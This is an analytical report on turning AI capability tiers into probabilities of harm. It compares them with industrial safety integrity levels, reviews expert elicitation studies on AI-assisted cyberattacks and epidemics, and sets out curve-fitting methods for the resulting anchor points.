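| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ (up to 1 in 1,000) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ (up to 1 in 10,000) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers use the probability of failure on demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and dangerous failures per hour for those that act more often or continuously. The two scales correspond because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. A function that has to act once a year and fails one time in 100 fails about once in 100 years, or once in a million hours. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* says that few functions need the top level, though railway signalling often does.

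### Working backwards from a tolerable risk

Under the standard's fifth part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), companies choose a level by first setting a tolerable risk, for example that a specified harm may happen no more than once in 100 million hours (about 11,400 years). They derive this limit from the law, regulators' guidance, industry standards and discussions with the people involved, and they normally make it stricter when the danger extends to the public. The limit is a judgment about what society will accept, so testing cannot determine it.

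Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once every ten years, and each time the vessel would burst and kill someone if nothing intervened. If the company tolerates one such accident in 20,000 years, the shutdown function may fail at most (1/20,000) ÷ (1/10), or one in 2,000, of the times it is needed. That falls in the SIL 3 band. If engineers add a relief valve that works nine times out of ten and fails independently of the shutdown function, the shutdown function may fail one time in 200, and SIL 2 is enough.

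The engineers still need the failure probability after they have assigned the level. A shutdown that fails almost one time in 1,000 is also SIL 3, but the vessel would then burst about once in 10,000 years, twice as often as the company tolerates. Redmill calls the SIL a convenient shorthand and points out that engineers could do without it because they have already worked out the figure it stands for.

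Some engineers sort the consequences, the exposure of people and similar factors into classes, then read the level off a chart instead of calculating it. The IEC still wants them to set the tolerable risk first. It suggests drawing the class boundaries so that even a case at the worst end of every class meets the target, which it admits is very conservative.

AI developers define their tiers by capability rather than probability. OpenAI specified the capabilities that make a model Critical, regardless of how likely the model is to cause harm.

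| | Safety integrity level | AI capability tier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A tolerable frequency of a specified harm | A description of what a model can do |
| Thing rated | A protective function | A model before safeguards |
| Probability | A numerical band defines the level | None |
| Effect of a higher rating | The protection must fail less often | The developer must add stronger protection |

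Unlike a SIL, which rates the protection, a capability tier rates the hazard. In the reactor example, the closest equivalent would be a rating of how violent the reaction can get. Engineers need that rating, but they wouldn't expect to learn from it how often the vessel will burst.

### Measured hardware and claimed software

The link between a SIL and a failure probability is strongest for hardware, because engineers keep records of how often parts wear out. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. BMW's engineers took component failure rates from databases and other evidence, combined them according to how the parts depend on one another, and checked the total against the limit for the level.

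Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or code rather than wear, and a mistake stays hidden until an input triggers it. Duplicating the system works well against worn-out parts but does little against these mistakes, because both copies contain them.

For software, therefore, the standard prescribes ways of working, with more rigorous design methods, reviews and tests at higher levels. IEC concedes that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of failures caused by design mistakes. But it allows developers to claim the target failure probability if they meet all the requirements, which it bases on industrial experience and judgment.

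A 2005 IEC text in Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* defends this arrangement. It generally limits numerical demonstration to random hardware failures and leaves software to qualitative assessment. On this view, the bands are still useful for comparing how well systems guard against design mistakes. "SIL 3 software" then means software built with techniques suited to a SIL 3 function, and does not imply a measured failure rate.

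Critics reply that people read it as a failure rate anyway. Redmill objects that a good process doesn't necessarily achieve the target, and that nobody could prove the target had been met if it did. Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls the reasoning circular. Developers rely on a recommended process because they can't measure the software's failure rate, so they can't measure whether the process succeeded either.

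Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, argues that no one has reliably shown that prescribed methods lead to good software, because much depends on how well people apply them. He imagines a company that gives the mathematical verification of its design to a summer intern. The company can tick the box for formal methods, but the intern may have misunderstood the requirements or checked a different design from the one used in the product. Ladkin wants developers to supply evidence about the software itself, such as a rigorous demonstration that the finished code meets its safety requirements.

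Bishop (2005) makes the most concrete criticism in *SILs and Software*, finding "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rates. He tested the link on a real 200,000-line program developed under a SIL 1-compliant process. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated from the trend that one or two dangerous faults remained.

He then calculated how often those remaining faults could cause failures. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up in testing, and one that almost never causes a failure adds little risk, so the worst case lies in between. If developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, the failure rate after T hours of testing is at most N / (2.718 × T), where N is the number of faults left. With one or two dangerous faults and 1,060 hours of testing, the worst case is one dangerous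 failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

This bound is a worst case, and the equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But Bishop reports empirical evidence suggesting that the true rate is at most ten times better than the bound, which would still leave the program well short of SIL 1. The program was safe enough in practice because other protections limited the damage a failure could do. One project can't show how often programs fall short like this, though Bishop says its data are fairly typical of SIL 1 developments.

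Bishop's point about program size doesn't depend on this project being typical. A given process leaves roughly the same number of faults per thousand lines. A million-line program therefore has about a thousand times as many faults as a thousand-line program, and the same process can't deliver the same failure rate for both.

According to Bishop, Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced safety integrity levels for programmable systems because people thought design mistakes couldn't be treated as probabilities. IEC 61508 later added the failure-rate bands. Attaching probabilities to the existing AI tiers would repeat that step.

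The IEC and its critics agree that these failure rates usually can't be measured, but they disagree about whether following the process entitles a developer to claim the number. The critics are right if the goal is an actual probability, because permission to claim a failure rate of one in 1,000 isn't evidence that the system fails that rarely.

The development process is still some evidence of how reliable a system is. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, partly because its developers had to meet SIL 3. The assessor then updates that confidence with test results. This seems a much better use of a SIL than reading the failure rate off the table, because it leaves a 10% chance that the system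 fails more often than its SIL allows.

Machine learning makes part of the problem easier because nobody expects a neural network to recognise every pedestrian, so BMW's engineers treated its misses as a rate to estimate. In an illustrative calculation by Werling and colleagues, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If they fail independently, the estimated chance that the car fails to brake is about one in 90,000. Testing the whole car would take about 100 times as many encounters to support the same estimate.

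All of this depends on independence, so the engineers used different kinds of sensor and trained their networks on separate data. They still relied on prescribed processes for ordinary software bugs.

### Aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators also start with a target. In the United States and Europe, they require each catastrophic failure condition on a large passenger aircraft (one that would normally destroy the aircraft) to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as less than about one occurrence per billion flight hours. This is the same rate as the strict end of SIL 4.

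Regulators derived the number from past accidents. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which allows each condition one per billion hours. Because this number defines "extremely improbable", the phrase is much more precise than OpenAI's "meaningful risk". But aviation shares IEC 61508's weakness on software, which regulators accept on evidence of how developers specified, reviewed and tested it.

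Carmakers' safety tiers are closer to those of AI developers. Their standard, ISO 26262, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, the strictest. Assessors rate how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the accident. They then use a table to find the level for that combination of ratings, without calculating an acceptable failure probability.

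Werling and colleagues show how much this can hide. In their example, which again uses illustrative numbers, a stopped vehicle blocks part of the lane once every 50 hours of driving. If the car doesn't react, it always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore cause 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002, deaths per hour. To keep deaths from this situation to one per billion hours, the car can fail to react in at most one of every two million encounters.

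The ASIL table rates this situation B, the second-lowest level. The permitted rate of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour falls on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in IEC 61508. The two scales aren't meant to match level for level, but few people who saw only "ASIL B" would guess that the car is allowed to fail just once in two million encounters.

A 1994 British guideline for vehicle software looks even more like an AI framework. It ranked failures by how hard the car would be to control and gave each rank an acceptable failure rate in words, from "reasonably possible" to "extremely improbable". Redmill reports that the guideline left out numbers because nobody could measure such low software failure rates with confidence. This was honest, but it gave engineers a second ordinal scale instead of a probability.

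### What a capability tier would need

For a capability tier to work like an integrity level, someone would first have to define a harm and set a tolerable frequency for it. Assessors would then have to estimate how often that harm would happen if people could use a model of that tier without safeguards. Dividing the tolerable frequency by this estimate gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that the safeguards may let through.

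Suppose a government tolerates one cyberattack of a defined size per 1,000 years from a given model, and assessors estimate that attackers would carry out one every five years if the model had no safeguards. The safeguards may then let through 0.001 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5%, of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If a more capable model doubled the rate of attacks, the limit would fall to 0.25%. A framework could define its tiers by bands of this percentage, and developers would then know from a "Critical" rating how reliable their safeguards have to be.

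In OpenAI's refusal tests, Astra let through 8.5% of jailbreak requests. To meet the invented limit of 0.5%, classifiers and monitoring would have to stop about 94% of what got past the refusals. This estimate treats each test request as if it were an attack and assumes that the layers fail independently. But a prompt that gets past the model's refusals may also get past a classifier trained on similar data.

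Attackers also make the arithmetic less reliable than it is for a reactor. A pressure surge occurs independently of the shutdown system's weak points, but an attacker looks for weak points and tries again after each failure. A developer would therefore need evidence from people trying to break the safeguards, as well as an average failure rate over typical requests. It would also need a limit on how low a failure rate anyone may claim. For industrial systems, IEC allows no claim below one failure in 100,000 demands for a single safety system, or below one in a billion hours if the system runs continuously.

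The calculation would also have to be specific to one use of the model. Redmill warns against assuming that a system that achieved a SIL in one application will be as safe in another that requires the same SIL. If OpenAI gives more people access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, more people may try to misuse them. The safeguards would then have to fail less often, even though the model is still rated Critical.

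## Collecting anchor points from experts, trials and records

To turn capability levels into probabilities of harm, analysts need direct estimates of the chance of harm at a few levels. The estimates for every other level depend on these anchor points. Analysts first need a precise question. They can then get anchor points from records of past harm, trials that compare people with and without a model, or experts.

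### Wording the question

An anchor question has the form "If a model could do X and no more, what is the chance of Y within a year, with safeguards Z in place?"

X should be something an evaluator can test. "Critical" is a poor choice, because the tier has no upper limit and OpenAI's cyber version of it covers two different abilities. A specific test result is better, ideally one that only just puts a model over the threshold. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI use the hardest benchmark task the model can solve, meaning that it succeeds more than nine times in ten on that task and on easier ones, and usually fails on harder ones. They also ask experts to consider what else such a model could probably do, since its usefulness to a criminal won't be limited to one test problem.

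Asking experts about a model that can do X "and no more" keeps them from picturing a stronger model. Without those last words, an expert may answer for every model that can do at least X, and the answer will rise with the expert's optimism about AI progress.

Y can be a final harm, such as a cyberattack that does $200 billion of damage, or one step toward it. Experts find a single step easier to judge, but someone then has to combine the steps.

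The question has to state Z explicitly because experts will otherwise make different assumptions about it. Suppose the chance of harm is 10% without safeguards and 1% with them. If half a panel assumes safeguards and the other half doesn't, the panel's average is 5.5%, which is not the chance of harm in either case. SaferAI asks experts to assume that attackers have full access to the model's abilities, and leaves the effect of safeguards to be estimated separately. Asking the same question with no model gives the baseline for calculating uplift.

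### What records and trials can supply

Past records are the natural source of the baseline. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the baseline for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, using police and government figures, security companies' data and press reports. They treat most of these figures as unaffected by AI because the data come from years when criminals made little use of it. As late as May 2024, GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises.

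Records of attacks have large gaps. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they notice, and may not report even those. These gaps can badly distort a success rate. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts and 50 succeed, but the records contain only 20 of the successes and 80 of the failures. The recorded success rate would be 20%, when the true rate is 5%.

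SaferAI had an expert review each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues sent one of them twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three. The test was small, but it is easy enough to repeat with every reviewer.

Records can't provide anchor points for capabilities that people haven't had time to misuse. For those, researchers can run an uplift trial, in which they randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without a model and compare how many succeed. This measures the model's effect directly, whereas records also reflect other changes in the world. But trials are expensive, and newer models soon surpass the ones tested.

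Trials also need many participants. If 5 of 80 people succeed without the model and 10 of 80 succeed with it, the success rate doubles, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 15.

Even a large, careful trial covers only part of the route to harm, usually with volunteers and a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, so someone still has to judge what the result means for real attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial would correspond to only a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Righetti, whose work Murray and colleagues describe, includes a hypothetical trial result in the anchor question, asking how much the chance of an epidemic would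 rise if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

### A two-hour workshop on one attack step

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts about a criminal group attacking a large company in a SaferAI pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They divided the scenario into six parts, from the number of such groups to the damage done, and asked only about the fourth, creating and deploying the malware. The experts had to assume that the group had completed the earlier steps and could use the AI model's full capabilities.

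The pilot followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. In IDEA, the experts talk between rounds to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. They don't have to agree, because the organisers combine the final answers mathematically.

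Murray and colleagues chose five Cybench tasks and ordered them by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve each one, from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each task, they asked experts how likely the group was to succeed with a model that could solve that task but none harder. They told the experts that the group's chance without a model was 25%, a figure professional forecasters had produced for another study.

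The two-hour workshop took place online. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and write an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise. They worked in two groups, which the organisers balanced so that each had people from the public and private sectors.

Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted, two of those couldn't attend, and two left after the first hour. Seven finished, but two of the seven had misunderstood the question, and Murray and colleagues excluded their answers. The published estimates therefore cover five people for all the tasks, and two more, presumably the ones who left early, for the two easiest. Averaging the final estimates within each group gives these figures:

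| Hardest task the model can solve (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to the individual estimates and concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. A model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

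### Why the groups disagreed

For the hardest task, Group A's average estimate was an uplift of 47 percentage points over the baseline, and Group B's was 13. Both groups had the same description of the task, and nobody disputed that the imaginary model could solve it. They disagreed about what this implied for a real attack.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard technical problems would give them something they lack. Its members also thought the harder tasks closely resembled the conditions of real malware development. Group B replied that each task is an isolated puzzle, whereas real attacks involve many connected problems at once. Its members argued that a model could solve every puzzle and still give criminals little help, especially as few of them know how to use a model well.

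Murray and colleagues use the term "inference gap" for the distance between a test result and what it means in the world, and argue that building more tests of the same kind won't close it. They are right about this dispute, because if a new model solved twenty more puzzles, Group A would be more worried and Group B could still say that puzzles aren't attacks. A trial in which people of modest skill try to complete a long, realistic operation with and without a model would bear on both arguments.

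Part of the gap between the groups may come from how the workshop ran. Group B's two remaining members gave identical final answers on each of the last three tasks. One of them explained that discussion had influenced a first estimate for the hardest task by shifting attention from how hard the task was to how well it represented a real network. By then, the members of each group had discussed all five tasks together, so the five final estimates are closer to two opinions than to five. Experts gave only their first answers to the first task before any discussion. Six of the seven in the published table lay between 25% and 35%, but the task was so easy that experts had little reason to move far from the baseline.

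The seventh answer was 75%, which its author cut to 30% after five minutes of discussion. The discussion seems to have corrected a misreading, which is what IDEA is meant to do. Two other misunderstandings came to light only after the workshop.

The question left much unspecified. Participants asked how well the company was defended, how skilled the criminals were with AI, and how long they had. Some assumed the model could solve the task reliably, while others assumed it had done so once. SaferAI later settled this with a rule of nine successes in ten. The time limit matters at least as much, since a group that would fail in a week might succeed in a year.

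### Estimates for a human-caused epidemic

The largest set of anchor points for biological harm comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked them for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then asked again under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026.

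The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, a fivefold increase, or 1.2 percentage points a year. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by about as much. If each rate held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

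The institute reports that the superforecasters gave similar results. This is mildly reassuring, because biologists might overrate a danger in their own field and generalists have less reason to. The institute's charts show 95% confidence intervals for the medians. These intervals describe how precisely the survey estimated the group's median, and they narrow as more people answer, even if the answers remain just as spread out. Anyone who uses 1.5% as an anchor point also needs the range of individual answers.

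Experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept model weights private and protected models against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase from 0.3%.

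A developer can't claim all of that reduction for its own safeguards, because the screening is up to governments and the companies that sell the material. Screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI, so it should push the baseline below 0.3%. The uplift remaining with all the measures in place is then more than the 0.1 percentage points calculated from the 0.3% baseline.

The 0.3% is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, which includes some chance that AI reaches the capability by then, so it is not quite a baseline for a world without the capability. For example, an expert might put the chance of reaching the capability at 5%, the risk if that happens at 1.5%, and the overall risk at 0.3%. The implied risk without the capability is then (0.3% − 0.05 × 1.5%) ÷ 0.95, or 0.24%, which makes the increase about sixfold.

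A bigger problem is that a surprising assumption can change people's other expectations. Most of the experts didn't expect a model to match the top virologists until after 2030. If asked to suppose that this happens by early 2026, they may conclude that AI is advancing much faster than they thought and that models will have many other dangerous abilities by 2028. The 1.5% would then include the effect of those abilities. Adding the words "and no more" to the question would have ruled this out.

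The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched the top team in April 2025. An expert who had given an overall forecast of 0.3%, and 1.5% if a model reached that level, would now have to revise their answers. They could consistently raise the overall forecast to 1.5%, or decide that the test had been easier to pass, and less informative about real danger, than it seemed. An anchor point therefore needs a date, and the organisers should ask the question again once a model reaches the level it describes.

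### Forecasts that don't name a capability

Many published probabilities of AI harm are not anchor points, although they look like them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts estimated how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause catastrophic harm between late 2025 and late 2030. On average, they put the probability at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities if organisations and governments carried on as before. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation.

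When the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, they had in mind whatever models they expected in that period. Suppose two of them say 20%, and both assume there is no risk unless models reach a certain capability level. One thinks there is an 80% chance that models reach that level, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if they do. The other thinks there is a 25% chance that models reach it, and an 80% chance of catastrophe if they do. The anchor point for that level is therefore 25% for the first expert and 80% for the second, but a reader can't work out either figure from the 20% alone.

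The range of harms causes a similar difficulty. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind and that the thresholds may not be equally serious. They describe their figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The figures were meant for deciding which risks deserve attention first, and they are much better suited to that than to estimating probabilities of harm.

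An expert's overall forecast can still be used to check their anchor points. Suppose an expert puts the five-year chance of catastrophe at 5% with High models and 40% with Critical ones, and thinks there is a 60% chance that models stay at High and a 40% chance that they reach Critical. The overall chance should then be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40%, or 19%. If the expert's overall forecast is 3%, the expert has to revise at least one of these figures.

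### Language models as simulated experts

Asking experts properly takes a lot of their time. For a second study, SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated ten factors at five capability levels for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which meant up to 50 estimates per person in each of two rounds. Murray and colleagues put the work at up to a month of part-time effort for one scenario, and SaferAI had nine scenarios to cover.

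SaferAI used language models for the rest. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary security experts with different backgrounds and prompted it to answer as each in turn. The model analysed what a benchmark task required, proposed a range, checked for over- or underconfidence, and gave a final estimate with reasons. A human expert then reviewed all the estimates for implausible values.

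Murray and colleagues summarise how SaferAI validated the approach. The simulated experts could identify from descriptions which Cybench tasks had taken people longest. Their estimates generally rose with task difficulty and moved in the right direction when SaferAI described a more skilled attacker or a better defended target. The estimates were also close to those of one of the pilot's two groups, apparently the cautious Group B, since Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts agreed with the more conservative humans.

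On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. When Murray and colleagues combined all the factors, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones.

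The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, although the prompt stated that the model could solve the easier ones too. In the espionage scenario, their estimates implied that access to the AI of 2025 would reduce the risk. Some of their written reasons mentioned AI tools hindering the attackers, but part of the reduction came from the width of their ranges.

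SaferAI calculates the mean of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 2 attacks a year and a range of 1 to 20. The mean is then (1 + 8 + 20) ÷ 6, or 4.8. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 2 but narrows the range to 1 to 4, the mean falls to 2.2. This more than halves the expected number of attacks, although nobody has argued that attacks will become rarer.

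Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more widely. They hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark and asked a simulated panel to predict it from the others. On three benchmarks, the predictions of their two leading models correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, but the panels' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber study, so this work isn't fully independent of it.

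We can learn little about harm from these correlations. Most of the accuracy came from the names of the AI systems in the questions, and without them the predictions were little better than noise. The test therefore shows that language models can roughly estimate how capable other models are. Groups A and B already agreed on what the model could do, so the test doesn't help settle their disagreement.

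When Lorenz and Fritz reran the SaferAI pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to Group A's, differing by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were even higher than GPT-5.1's. The estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts had been closer to those of the cautious human group. Agreement with human experts is therefore a weak test when the experts differ this much, because a simulated panel can pass by matching either group.

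Five simulated experts shouldn't count as five independent opinions. Using a version of the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that estimates from different personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points at first, and by 0.5 after the personas saw a summary of one another's answers. Estimates from the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Using several models therefore adds more variety than adding personas.

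Simulated panels are more useful for finding faults in a question. In the ransomware study, a briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. Experts had to estimate the amount paid, but four of the five simulated experts on each model started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz saw this in the reasoning, they reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Organisers could test their questions this way before putting them to a human panel.

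*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop, describes simulated experts as a possible replacement for or supplement to human experts, because few people know both AI and a field such as virology. On the evidence so far, simulated experts work better as a supplement. They can estimate the less important factors, while people estimate those that affect the result most.

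### Order, panel size and pooling

In the pilot, participants saw the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some said they felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. Organisers could give each expert the tasks in a different random order, or show each expert only one capability level. The second option removes the pressure completely but would need five times as many experts to cover five levels. In the nine-person study, Murray and colleagues showed the experts all the tasks at once, which they suspect also encouraged steadily rising estimates.

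The estimates in the pilot rise with difficulty partly because experts think harder tasks indicate more danger, and perhaps partly because experts feel they should give a higher number for each later question. This effect of question order can be mistaken for knowledge, so the fall in Group A's average from 42% to 39% at the third task is informative. Two of the group's members suspected that the task had taken people so long for reasons other than technical difficulty, and they held to that view even though the order may have pushed them towards higher estimates.

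IDEA addresses overconfidence by asking for four numbers: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Experts vary in how well they set these ranges. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. One participant gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline for the same factor, probably because they had overlooked the baseline.

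With so few people, the method of pooling can change the anchor point. The five final estimates for the pilot's hardest task were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%. Their mean is 58% and their median is 70%. If one of the people who said 70% had left early, the mean would have dropped to 55% and the median to 54%. If the organisers had given equal weight to each of the two groups instead of each of the five people, the mean would have been 55%.

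None of these averages matches what anyone in the workshop believed, since no one's final estimate was between 38% and 70%. It is better to keep both views in the analysis and see whether they lead to different decisions. SaferAI does something similar in its later work, using a simulation that repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the total risk. Because each run uses only one expert's views, the final distribution shows the disagreement as a wide spread or separate peaks.

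The choice of pooling method matters even more for rare events. Suppose five experts put the annual chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%, nearly eight times as high. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability, because a one in five chance that the risk is 10% contributes two percentage points. The median is less affected by someone who misread the question, as two of the seven people who finished the pilot did. A single expert accounts for 86% of the mean here, so the organisers should find out why that person said 10% before they choose between the mean and the median.

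## Fitting a curve that never falls

Experts can estimate the chance of harm at only a few capability levels, and most models fall between those levels. To get a probability for these models, analysts use the experts' estimates as anchor points and fit a monotone curve to them, meaning a curve that never falls as capability rises. SaferAI's malware pilot supplies five anchor points, enough to compare the main methods on real estimates.

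The table gives the average final estimate of the five experts who answered for every task. The last column is the result of the correction explained below.

| Hardest task the model can solve (fastest human time) | Average estimate | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 42 minutes | 36.0% | 35.7% |
| 123 minutes | 35.4% | 35.7% |
| 244 minutes | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| 330 minutes | 58.2% | 58.2% |

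The average dips slightly between 42 and 123 minutes. Taken literally, the dip means that criminals would do a little worse with the more capable model, even though that model could presumably solve the easier task too.

### Pooling estimates that are out of order

Statisticians remove such dips with isotonic regression. They put the estimates y₁, y₂, …, yₙ in order of capability and look for the fitted values f₁, f₂, …, fₙ that minimise

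Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)², subject to f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ … ≤ fₙ.

The weight wᵢ can be the number of people each estimate is based on. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the curve except that it doesn't fall.

The most popular way to find the solution is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which *Centered Isotonic Regression* (Oron and Flournoy, 2017) describes for medical trials that test several doses. The algorithm works up from the lowest level until it reaches a value smaller than the one before. It replaces both with their weighted average, then compares that average with its neighbours and includes any that are still out of order in the average.

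In the pilot, 27.0 and 36.0 are in order, but 35.4 is lower than 36.0, so the algorithm replaces those two with their average, 35.7. It stops there because 35.7 lies between 27.0 and 48.2. The squared error is 2 × 0.3², or 0.18, the smallest possible for a sequence that never falls. With larger dips, the algorithm may have to average more values. Starting from 20, 30, 26 and 22, it first averages 30 and 26 to get 28. Since 22 is still lower, it averages 30, 26 and 22 together, which gives 20, 26, 26 and 26.

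The fitted values also have a direct formula, which *Adversarial Sign-Corrupted Isotonic Regression* (2022) calls surprising for a method that assumes so little. For the third task, the formula uses the average of every run of neighbouring tasks that includes it. The lowest average is 32.8 among runs that start at the first task, 35.7 among those that start at the second, and 35.4 among those that start at the third. The fitted value is the largest of these three, 35.7, the same answer as before.

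The algorithm also works on the raw successes and failures of an uplift trial. *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (2024) describes this version, in which each outcome is 0 or 1 and the average of a pool is a probability. Suppose eight people attempt a task with models of increasing capability, and their results are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The fitted probabilities are 0% for the first two, 50% for the next two, 67% for the next three and 100% for the last. The 0% is based on two people and the 100% on one, which is too few to conclude that a model is harmless or certain to succeed.

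Pooling treats the two estimates in a dip as equally likely to be wrong, but the experts' written reasons in the pilot suggest otherwise. One expert, whose final estimate fell from 45% to 40%, wrote that the previous model could be more useful for making malware, because the third task was tedious and needed less creativity. But a model whose hardest task is the third should also be able to do the second. If the expert overlooked this, the right correction is to raise only the third estimate, to 45%. Doing the same for the other expert whose estimate fell gives averages of 36.0% and 37.0%. The difference is small here, but with a dip of 20 points it would be worth asking the experts what they meant before pooling.

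The result also depends on whether analysts average the experts' answers before or after fitting. Only two of the five experts gave a lower number for the third task. Fitting a monotone curve to each expert's answers and then averaging the curves gives 35.2% and 36.2%, so the flat stretch disappears.

Oron and Flournoy dislike flat stretches because researchers usually assume that a higher dose has a strictly larger effect. Their centered isotonic regression replaces each pool with a single point at the average dose. In the pilot, that point would be 35.7% at 82.5 minutes. Straight lines from it to the neighbouring points give 31.0% at 42 minutes and 38.8% at 123 minutes, whereas the experts' averages were 36.0% and 35.4%.

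Such a shift makes sense in a drug trial, where a dip usually means that one small group of patients happened to respond too often or another too rarely. It is harder to defend for the pilot, because it overrides the experts' judgment that a particular task was less relevant than its solve time suggested.

### Drawing the curve between the anchor points

Oron and Flournoy call straight lines between the points "arguably the safest solution" when there are few data. A model whose hardest task takes people 180 minutes is 57 minutes past the third anchor point, and the gap to the fourth is 121 minutes. The straight line gives 35.7 + (57 ÷ 121) × 12.5, or 41.6%. Nobody knows how the true curve bends between the two points, so even perfect anchor points would leave some error.

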